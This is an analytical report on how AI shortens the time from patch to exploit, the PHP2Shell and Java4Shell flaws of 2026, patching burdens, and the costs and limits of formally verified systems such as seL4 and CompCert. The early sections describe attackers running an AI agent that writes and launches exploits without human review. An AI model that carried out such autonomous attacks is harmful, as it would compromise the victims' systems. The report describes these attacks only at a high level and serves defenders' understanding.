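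Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that among flaws attackers did exploit, the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By comparison, organisations took 55 days to repair half of the flaws on the government's list. Even before the AI models of 2026, an attacker interested in a flaw could usually start exploiting it while most owners were still exposed.

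AI can shorten the attacker's work further. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers that attackers combined and exploited as zero-days in late August. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, attackers who were probably also using language models began a campaign against hundreds of organisations. In one case they controlled the organisation's whole Windows network within minutes of getting in.

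In November Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating the whole process. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found an unprotected server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several language models. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education sites.

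Two months earlier, Google had said it had seen no fully automatic attacks of this kind. One server is weak evidence of how common they are, and a note in the configuration file described the system as a pilot. Google also found that such tools currently leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. But the operator no longer needs a skilled person to work on each new patch, so it can try patches that were previously not worth anyone's time. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days.

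AI also produces many exploits that do not work. Markovic reports that defenders face large numbers of these and may need to check each one before ignoring it.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of CVEs, by VulnCheck's count. The true share must be higher, because a careful attacker may leave no trace. Still, most flaws are probably too hard to exploit, too rare or too unrewarding to be worth an attacker's effort. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has said that bugs found by AI can be unusual and difficult to exploit, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026).

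If attackers eventually used the same small share of the 100,000 entries published in 2026 by mid-November, they would use about 1,400 of them, compared with about 670 of the entries for all of 2025. Google's figures suggest that exploitation is rising along with disclosure. According to Markovic, both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

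If an organisation has 200 unpatched CVEs and each has a 1.4% chance of being among those that attackers use, there is a 94% chance that attackers use at least one of them. The real figure depends on the software, since attackers prefer popular programs that they can reach over the internet. An organisation that repairs flaws in those programs first can safely leave many others for later.

The share also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against thousands of victims. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows file sharing. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world by itself, locking people out of their files. A count like VulnCheck's would include this as one flaw, even though Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the 236 National Health Service trusts in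 England.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers repaired two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. The developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024.

In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation for the delay. An outside audit had found the flaw, but nobody knew a way to use it to run code on a server. Every proposed repair might stop existing programs from working, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. The few developers who understood that part of the code had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for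 months.

PHP's developers had reasonably given a low priority to a flaw that nobody had been able to exploit. Then the security company Calif, working with AI, built working exploits for it, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Other projects also keep lists of old bugs that seemed harmless, and they have good reason to look through them again now that exploits take less work to write.

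Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details of the PHP flaws leaked before the patches were released on 21 October. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. The flaws were no longer zero-days, because PHP's developers already knew about them, but website owners had no patch to install during those four days.

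When the patches arrived, many system owners spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Fortinet, Red Hat and other companies had to check their own products. The new releases covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers were running outdated versions.

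Some owners, including the Dutch government and the European Patent Office, took their websites offline because they decided they could not patch in time, according to EconoTimes. This protected them but left users without access to the websites.

By 30 October, Whittaker judged that mass website break-ins had largely been averted. The case suggests that a severe flaw in most of the web need not lead to disaster, at least when owners and governments react quickly. It is weaker evidence about quiet intrusions, which owners might not discover for months.

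PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One existed because the October patch was incomplete, so owners who had rushed to install that patch had to update again.

### The Java flaw and the November outages

Calif also found the next major flaw, which was in Java. On 17 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to patch it at once (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). The flaw could let an outsider crash Java's runtime, the program that runs Java code, or take over a server without a password. Much of the runtime is written in C++, so a Java program can suffer a memory error even if its own code contains none.

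Oracle released a patch and gave the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Owners had difficulty finding every copy, because other companies' applications often include Java. Silverman (2026) reports in *How Java4Shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* that researchers took over test installations of several widely used business products running on default settings. The harm to banks and hospitals that her article describes is hypothetical.

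Several large systems also failed that month. Microsoft's cloud services broke down, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for hours. The following week, a classified network at the National Security Agency went down for days, and Apple and JPMorgan Chase had shorter outages. Hendrix and Faler cite a *Wall Street Journal* article suggesting that hurried patching was itself causing failures.

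The suggestion is plausible, since any change to a complicated system can break it. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But Hendrix and Faler don't connect any of the November outages to a particular patch. Whittaker (2026), in *this week in security*, blames decades of technical debt, meaning old shortcuts and outdated parts that organisations have put off replacing. The two explanations could both be right, because an old and poorly understood system is more likely to fail when someone patches it in a hurry. Both are also consistent with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the country was "not under systemic attack", which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*.

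The timing is weak evidence too, because outages sometimes cluster by chance. Suppose 100 prominent organisations each have one failure a year, at a random time, that makes national news. About one week in eight would then have four or more of these failures. Failures at the aviation authority and the National Security Agency are much rarer, so November may still have been unusual. A record showing that a system failed just after an update and recovered once engineers removed the update would be stronger evidence.

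### Who does the repairs

Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Few organisations could afford to do the same.

Money also does less to speed up repairs upstream, at least in the short term. A contractor can install a patch on a thousand machines, but cannot quickly learn enough about the core of PHP to write one. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who fix bugs in their spare time. The companies that use the code mostly rely on someone else to pay for its upkeep, as Varian's model predicts.

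Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven each. If each report takes a day to check and repair, that is a week and a half of work for a paid developer and perhaps several months of weekends for a volunteer. The burden is uneven. In Anthropic's list of published CVEs, the encryption library wolfSSL and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP each have a dozen or more. Other people are sending reports too, and Garrity says open-source projects and companies' own security teams have told VulnCheck they are overwhelmed.

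Maintainers can respond by asking for better reports. A report with a reliable demonstration of the flaw, an honest severity rating and a tested patch may save a maintainer most of a day. But the maintainer still has to decide whether the patch would break something else, which was the main difficulty for PHP.

### Who can keep up

Organisations that run their software centrally have the best chance of patching a flaw before attackers exploit it. If a document server is a cloud service, its maker can patch it overnight for every customer. The maker can first try the patch on 1% of its machines and undo the change if something breaks. If the company instead sells copies to 10,000 offices, each office's administrator has to decide when to install the patch. Cloud customers still have to patch any programs they run on the service themselves, and a bad central update can affect every customer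 at once.

Hospitals find it harder to repair known flaws. The maker of a scanner or an infusion pump often has to test and approve an update before the hospital can install it, and staff cannot restart a machine while a patient depends on it. Hospitals may also keep using such machines after the maker stops supplying updates.

Electricity and water companies have similar problems with the equipment that controls their plants. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and engineers install patches only then, a new patch will wait six months on average, while attackers may need only days to exploit the flaw. Hendrix and Faler report that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned in November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. The forecast comes from a company that sells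 the AI models involved, but infrastructure operators were too slow to patch long before those models existed.

Until they can patch, these organisations have to rely on other defences, such as keeping the equipment off the internet. Cheap embedded devices, such as cameras and routers, are often the worst case, because they may have no automatic updates and their owners may not realise they contain software. If the maker has gone out of business, nobody will write a patch, and the owner can only disconnect or replace the device.

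## What high-assurance software has cost to build

A few organisations have tried to remove nearly all the flaws from a system before anyone used it, and some recorded the cost.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The main flight software of the US Space Shuttle had about 420,000 lines of code. Charles Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that the last three versions had one error each, and that the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. Fishman puts the number of errors in a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000.

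A team of 260 people looked after this one program. According to C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, which summarises Fishman's article, the team had a budget of $35 million a year and over 40,000 pages of specifications. The budget works out to $83 per line of code each year. Ten years at that rate would cost over $800 per line, mainly to maintain a program that already existed.

The team was guarding against accidents, so its record is weak evidence of how the software would have fared against an attacker. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes four computers on the Shuttle that ran identical copies of the software and compared results every three or four milliseconds, so that a faulty computer could be dropped at once. This protected against broken hardware, but an input that exploited a software flaw would have had the same effect on all four machines.

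### Class A1

In 1983 the US government published the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating the security of computers, with seven classes from D up to A1. For a system to reach A1, its maker had to write a mathematical model of the system's security policy and prove that the design followed it. The policy was mainly about classified information. For example, a program working at the "unclassified" level must never receive any information from one at the "secret" level.

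A1 did not require a proof about the code itself. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), early drafts included a higher class, A2, that required one, but the final version kept it only as speculation about what might lie beyond A1. Even without that requirement, only four of the 76 evaluations that Lipner lists from 1984 to 1998 were at A1.

The best cost records come from LOCK, a system that a team at Honeywell began building for the US government in 1987. The team later became a separate company, Secure Computing. Because LOCK was built under a government contract, staff had to log their hours against more than 300 tasks. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) uses those logs to work out what the proofs cost.

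The project took about five years and $23 million. Its trusted computing base had 115,887 lines of code, over 13 times as many as seL4's C code. Writing and testing that code took 64,448 hours, and the formal specifications and proofs added 37,581 hours, or 58%. Formal specification and proof, together with extra checks on the encryption, added 26% to the cost of the software as a whole.

The proofs seem to have been worth the money for the parts they covered. They uncovered 68% of the security flaws the team found in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. But when the company turned LOCK into a product for passing email between military networks, formal methods could have detected only 14% of the flaws it found. The formal model covered secrecy but left out other things customers cared about, such as speed and reliability.

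LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. Secure Computing had the specifications and proofs, but the evaluators could still have demanded expensive revisions, and the company was too small and new to take that risk. It gave the documents to its customers instead.

### Why DEC cancelled its VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel let one computer run several operating systems at different levels of classification. A prototype was running by 1984 and customers were testing the product by late 1989. DEC cancelled it in 1990.

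Lipner, the manager responsible, says the market was too small. The VAX models the kernel ran on had become slow and expensive. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office computers, and customers complained. Many customers were also replacing large shared computers with individual workstations, which made dividing up one machine less useful. US export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to close allies. DEC could have dealt with some of these problems, but did not expect to earn back the money.

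Akerlof's account of the market for lemons, in which buyers cannot judge quality, does not fit this case very well. Buyers could have recognised a better product by its A1 rating, but too few bought one. The rating may even have hurt sales, since it took years to earn and left the product out of date. Lipner adds that commercial customers had no use for the higher classes' strict secrecy rules, so the makers had to recover their costs from a few government buyers.

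### How the seL4 proof works

*seL4* reports a proof, completed in 2009, that covers the kernel's code as well as its design. The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel and proved that each one follows the one above it. The program Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

The top description is the abstract specification, which is about 4,900 lines long and defines what the kernel does but not how. For example, it specifies only that the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, may choose any program that is ready to run or leave the processor idle.

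The middle description is an executable model, which specifies how the kernel does these things. In this model, the scheduler must search its waiting lists from highest priority to lowest and choose the first program that is ready. The team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language well suited to mathematical reasoning, and translated it automatically into the form that Isabelle/HOL needs. The lowest description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand to make it fast.

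A refinement proof links two of these descriptions. Suppose the C code and the executable model are in matching states, with the same programs waiting in the same order. The proof must show that the model could also do whatever the C code does next, and that their states would match again afterwards. If this holds for every operation, the C code can never do anything the model forbids. A second proof of the same kind links the executable model to the abstract specification. Together, the two proofs show that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

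Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, each entry in a waiting list might have to point correctly to its neighbours. The proof has to cover the whole kernel, because a stray write outside the code that edits the lists could also damage them. The team proved about 80 invariants for the executable model, which took 80% of the effort of linking it to the abstract specification.

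The abstract specification also shows how much depends on what people choose to state. Its scheduler rule would allow a kernel that always left the processor idle. The executable model rules this out, but only because someone thought to write a stricter rule.

The kernel's programmers had to give up some common features of C, such as jumps to arbitrary labels and calls to functions whose addresses the program looks up as it runs. The finished proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the start-up code, and did not cover 600 lines of assembly code. It was about 200,000 lines long, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the proofs had passed 600,000 lines by 2017, after the team had added features and proved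 further properties.

### What each line of seL4 cost

The quoted costs per line for seL4 differ mainly because they include different things. The main sources are Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, microkerneldude's blog post, and *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* by Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014).

| Cost per line | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
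| About $700 | All 25 person-years, including new tools and some models that the team never used | Klein |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years spent on verifying the kernel itself | Klein |
| $362 + $78 | The proof of correctness, plus later proofs of security properties | Potts and colleagues |
| Under $400 | Design, coding and proof, without the one-off tools | microkerneldude |
| About $230 | An estimate for the same team doing a similar kernel again | Klein |
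| $1,000 | A rule of thumb for traditional certification at the second-highest of the Common Criteria's seven levels | Trustworthy Systems |

Klein's figures are consistent, since they all imply a cost of about $250,000 per person-year. The $700 figure is probably the best guide for an organisation planning its first project of this kind, because it would need new tools and would make false starts. The lower figures are a better guide for a team that already has the tools and experience.

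The comparison with $1,000 is too favourable to seL4. Green Hills gave that estimate around 2006 for its own high-assurance microkernel, and it covers everything from design to the final certificate, while the seL4 figures leave out the cost of certification. However, the seL4 work produced stronger evidence that the code matches the design, because traditional certification at that level links the two only by testing and inspection. Klein accepts that the comparison is not entirely fair. All the seL4 figures come from parties with an interest in the result, including General Dynamics, which helped to write the 2014 paper and planned to sell products based on the kernel.

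Lipner reports that in 2014 the US body that runs evaluations for Common Criteria certification decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It now limits evaluations to tests of particular features.

The project's members also disagree about how much more a verified kernel costs than an ordinary one. The blog post puts it at two to three times as much, and Klein and colleagues at about five times. Both may be right, because the ratio depends on what is counted and what seL4 is compared with. Designing, coding and proving seL4 took about 13.5 person-years, and the tools took another nine. Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof, took about six person-years, which gives a ratio of 2.3 if seL4's tools are left out. A standard formula for estimating programming effort gives only four person-years for an ordinary kernel of seL4's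 size. Using that estimate and including the tools, the ratio is 5.6.

### Other verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies. Proofs about C programs compiled with it therefore don't have to assume that the compiler translates them correctly. Xavier Leroy, who led the work at the French research institute Inria, reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which about 14% were the compiler itself. It has since become a commercial product.

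Yale University's CertiKOS is a kernel of about 6,500 lines that can run on several processors at once. The seL4 team had avoided the problem of handling multiple processors by verifying only a single-processor version of its kernel.

Microsoft's Project Everest, which began in 2016 with Inria and other partners, set out to verify the software that protects web traffic. Its encryption library, EverCrypt, took roughly 120,000 lines of code, specification and proof, from which the researchers' tools generated more than 40,000 lines of C and assembly code. Encryption is well suited to verification because the code is fairly small and published standards, which rarely change, define exactly what it must compute.

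Amazon spent four years building a new authorisation engine for its cloud service, with a proof that it is correct, and began using it in 2024. The engine checks whether the sender of each request is allowed to do what the request asks. It handles about a billion requests a second, so even an expensive proof costs very little per request. It also ran three times as fast as the old engine, because engineers could make bold improvements and use the proof to check that they had broken nothing. The four years are calendar time, not a measure of the person-years of work.

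Amazon and Microsoft could pay for this because they run the software themselves. They bear much of the loss if it fails and do not have to convince a buyer that the proof has value.

### Why the ratio of proof to code misleads

Researchers often compare such projects by the ratio of lines of proof to lines of code, and treat a lower ratio as a sign of progress. Heiser, one of the leaders of the seL4 project, argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that this ratio means very little.

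His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in increasing order, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If it also requires every number in the result to be in the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification has to require that each number appear as often in the result as in the input. Each added condition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so the ratio of proof to code rises as the proof becomes more useful.

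Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues that found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved, so doubling the specification would make the proof about four times as long. The table gives Heiser's counts in thousands of lines, and the last column divides the size of the proof by the square of the size of the specification. SeKVM is a verified core for the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of verified applications from Microsoft.

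| | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 5 | 2.7 |

By the usual ratio of proof to code, SeKVM needed only a third as much proof as seL4. Adjusting for the size of the specification makes the two about equal. Ironclad is lower on both measures, probably because its team used a tool that finds many proof steps automatically. Heiser doubts that such tools could soon handle anything as complicated as seL4.

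Heiser has an obvious reason to prefer a measure that makes seL4 look better, and four systems are too few to test a law. CertiKOS does not fit the pattern. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) puts the CertiKOS proofs at nearly 200,000 lines, about twice Heiser's figure, and this uncertainty is another reason not to rely on the ratios.

If the square law is roughly right, splitting a 10,000-line specification into ten independent parts of 1,000 lines each would reduce the proof needed to a tenth, plus whatever it takes to show that the parts fit together. The seL4 team proved two functions of BilbyFS correct, a file system more modular than seL4 that they wrote in a language designed for verification. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the sample was only 500 lines, and BilbyFS used about twice as much processor time as ordinary C versions.

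A microkernel like seL4 is hard to divide in this way, because nearly every part of it depends on the others.

### A price for Linux

Linux has about 31.4 million lines of code, according to the technology site Phoronix. At $400 a line, designing, writing and proving that much code would cost about $12.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could each afford that, since each plans to spend more than ten times as much on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

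But this estimate is almost certainly too low. Linux is about 3,600 times the size of seL4, so multiplying by a fixed price per line amounts to assuming that Linux is 3,600 independent kernels. Suppose instead that the specification grows in proportion to the code, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

| If Linux divides into | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3,600 independent parts of 8,700 lines | $12.6 billion |
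| 314 independent parts of 100,000 lines | $144 billion |
| A single part | $45 trillion |

None of these figures is a forecast, and the last mostly shows that nobody could do the job that way. The cost would depend on how far engineers could separate the parts of Linux, and the table leaves out the work of proving that the parts fit together. Klein thought that proving the full correctness of systems with millions of lines of code was infeasible with the methods of the time.

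Linux would also be harder to verify line for line. It runs on many processors at once and on a huge variety of hardware, and it uses the features of C that the seL4 programmers gave up. Nobody has written down exactly what all of it should do. But a proof would not need to cover all of Linux, because much of it is drivers for devices that any one computer does not have. Proving memory safety alone would also take far less work than proving full correctness.

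Changes to the code would then require repairs to the proof. The seL4 team added a system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) that combined several existing ones. Writing it took a day, and repairing the proof took just under a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. A change to Linux that required the same share of the original proof effort would cost about $2.1 billion, even at the lowest estimate.

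Ordinary changes would also be expensive. Linux developers make tens of thousands of changes a year. Many of these fix coding mistakes, which a proof would have prevented. If 30,000 of the other changes each needed a week of work on the proof, that would take about 600 person-years, or $150 million, every year. At the Shuttle's rate of $83 a line, maintaining Linux would cost $2.6 billion a year.

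### What is scarce besides money

At seL4's rate of 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, even the cheapest version of the Linux project would take about 44,000 person-years. In the 1980s, probably fewer than 200 people in the world could do such work. There are more now, but a company with $12.6 billion to spend could not hire enough of them, and training more takes years. The shortage could ease considerably if AI systems learn to write most of the proofs.

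Requirements can change while a system is being built, and hiring more specialists would not prevent that. LOCK's designers planned for users at text-only terminals, just as customers were moving to workstations with windows and graphics. The same shift hurt DEC's kernel. A proof takes years to finish and is expensive to change, so it suits jobs that will still be done the same way a decade later, such as flying the Shuttle or encrypting web traffic.

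Engineers can often avoid the problem of size by trusting less of the system. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of classification, and must never let information pass between them. The device needs Linux, about a million lines of code, to handle the network traffic, but each running copy of Linux can reach only one network. When the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager shuts that copy down, wipes the network cards and starts a fresh copy for the other network. Even an attacker who completely controlled Linux could not carry secrets from one network to the other.

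The owner therefore has to trust only seL4, the 2,000 lines of the router manager and the hardware. At $400 a line, the two pieces of software would cost about $4.3 million to build and prove, whereas a million lines of verified Linux would cost at least $400 million. But the proof would cover only that one property, so an attacker inside Linux could still read or destroy any data that passed through it on the network it was connected to.

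Designs like this work only if customers will do without some features. The device's users can reach only one network at a time, cannot copy anything between networks, and have to wait a second or two while Linux restarts. An intelligence agency might accept these limits, but an office that bought a document server to share files probably would not.

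## What attackers and auditors found in high-assurance systems

The best public test of high-assurance engineering was DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a drone and a helicopter, and paid a separate red team of professional attackers to break into them. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the exercise in *The HACMS program*.

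### DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter

The engineers tried their methods on a small open-source quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. The red team could read all the source code and design documents, but could attack only remotely. Everyone assumed the hardware worked correctly.

Before the rebuild, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

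The engineers then broke up the quadcopter's single block of software and replaced most of it. They rewrote the flight control and radio code in Ivory, a new language that compiles to memory-safe C. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, though it lacked some of the original's navigation features. The engineers proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that every valid message the aircraft received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

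This first result is weak evidence about the value of proof, because the original quadcopter had no security. Checking who sent each message would have stopped the earlier attack, and many engineers could have added that check without proving anything.

The second round was a better test. The engineers gave the quadcopter a second computer, which ran seL4 with two compartments. One held the proved code, including the radio software, and the other held ordinary Linux with a program for the camera. They then gave the red team full administrator control of Linux, so only the barrier between the compartments protected the proved code. After six weeks the team had not broken out of the Linux compartment. In one test they attacked from inside Linux during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety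 pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report from Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft left the area its software was meant to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. The radio links had weaknesses because DARPA had decided early on to leave much of communications security out of the programme. Some engineers who were not experts in the tools thought they had proved more than they had.

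The red team also found a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message, such as an operator's "land now" command, and sends it again later. The copy may still look authentic, so a proof that the aircraft discards unauthenticated messages does not rule out this attack.

HACMS is strong evidence that a small proved core can contain an attacker who already controls the software next to it. It is weaker evidence about top-tier attackers, who can spend years on a target rather than six weeks, and who may tamper with the hardware or recruit someone with access to it. In the last phase, the engineers demonstrated that neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone, but testing particular attacks covers less than an open-ended search would.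 DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

### Random programs against a proved compiler

The HACMS attackers had a few weeks, but an automated attack can continue for years. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version printed 7 and the others printed 12, at least one compiler had a bug.

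Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known free compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

CompCert, the compiler with a proof, was among them, but Fisher and colleagues explain that its bugs were all outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the front end, the stage that first reads the source code, which Leroy's team had not yet verified. Another problem was that the proof's model of the processor omitted a limit on the numbers an instruction could contain. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the real instruction had room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In this case the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the code.

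Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages in about six years of processor time, though it found bugs in the same stages of every other compiler tested. This is unusually good evidence because Csmith had found hundreds of errors in comparable programs. But it covers only the kind of code Csmith could generate, which at the time excluded floating-point numbers, strings and recursion, among other features.

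CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end. The seL4 team extended its proof to the machine instructions, so owners no longer had to trust the compiler. An assumption in a proof can therefore be replaced with another proof later, if somebody is willing to pay for the work.

### Sixteen bugs around three proved systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. The protocols for this are very hard to get right, which is why researchers had set out to prove them correct.

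By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca's team found 16 bugs. Some could crash a server or give users wrong answers.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk or its users | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that ran or checked the proof | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

In one of the 11, the proof treated each user's command as a single unit, but the connecting code turned commands into text and used certain characters to separate their parts. A user who typed those characters could make the server read extra commands, which the proved code then carried out correctly. One of the specification problems, in IronFleet, would have allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. In one of the tool failures, the software reported a successful check after the program doing the proving had crashed.

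The systems had at least 16 bugs, and they were research prototypes whose builders had spent most of their effort on the proofs. But as with CompCert, the bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code at the edge of what the proofs covered. This helps defenders, and the team built a testing kit for that code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 known bugs.

### Recent flaws in and beneath verified code

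Potts and colleagues list three assumptions behind every proof: the mathematical model matches the real system, the stated property is the one people want, and the proof tool is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. Recent cases include problems with the first and third assumptions, and with code that nobody had proved.

Libcrux is a library of encryption software, parts of which its developers have verified. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that its version of a new signature standard gave different results on different computers. The fault was in a short function for ARM processors that lack a particular instruction. The function was supposed to replace that instruction with several steps, but it calculated the wrong result. It had not been verified, and the proofs of the code that used it relied on it being correct.

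Kiran Gopinathan reported a similar case in April 2026, from a test of the compression program lean-zip. The program has a proof, written in the programming language and proof assistant Lean, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Over 100 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program relies on to manage memory. They also found that a damaged file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

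The overflow in the runtime is the more worrying of the two, because it could also affect other programs that use the same runtime as lean-zip, even ones that have been proved correct.

Sometimes a proof contains unproved assumptions. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, accepts any statement marked "assume" without proof, which is useful in unfinished work. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used the language model Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each element points to the one before it and the one after. Claude reduced the number of assumptions in the proof from 75 to 11, and Verus then reported 45 items verified and no errors. The remaining 11 all concerned whether the chain of links matched the sequence of elements it was supposed to represent, which is much of what a user of the list would care about. The researchers state this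 openly, but a customer who saw only the Verus summary would not know it.

Proof tools also contain ordinary bugs. Donaldson reports that researchers used Csmith to find 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and that fuzzing exposed bugs in the verifier and compiler of Dafny, a language designed for verification.

Donaldson's group tested commercial tools that chip makers use to check that a hardware design matches its description in a programming language. Suppose a complicated design always produces 5, but the tool wrongly reports that it could produce 7. The researchers would then use the tool to try to prove that the design produces 7, and sometimes the proof would succeed. The tools' makers have confirmed and fixed these bugs. Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in proof tools are a serious danger in practice. An engineer would seldom find a false proof by accident,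 though an AI system that tries millions of candidate proofs might do so more often.

One defence is to keep the part that must be correct very small. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, checks every proof step in a compact core and can write out the proof for a separate, simpler program to check. But Donaldson stresses that no checker can catch a wrong specification, so people have to review and test specifications as carefully as code.

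### Careful design without a full proof

Software can be unusually secure without a proof. In the mid-1990s Daniel J. Bernstein wrote qmail, a program for handling email, at a time when the leading alternative was notorious for security flaws. He divided it into small programs that ran under separate user accounts and did not trust each other. He also replaced C's error-prone functions for handling text with his own. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole. Ten years later he reported that users had found four bugs in version 1.0, none a security hole.

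Not everyone agreed with the second part. In 2005 Georgi Guninski had pointed out that qmail stored some lengths as 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero when they get too large, as in the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. On a computer with enough memory, an enormous message could make qmail set aside too little space and write past the end of it. Bernstein refused to pay, arguing that nobody would give several gigabytes of memory to each copy of the program that receives mail.

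That was a reasonable answer for the program he named. But in 2020 the security company Qualys showed that a different part of qmail, the program that delivers mail to each user, had no such memory limit in a standard installation. Qualys used the flaw to run its own code on a mail server remotely. The design had depended on a memory limit that didn't apply to every component, and 15 years passed before anyone published an attack that exploited this.

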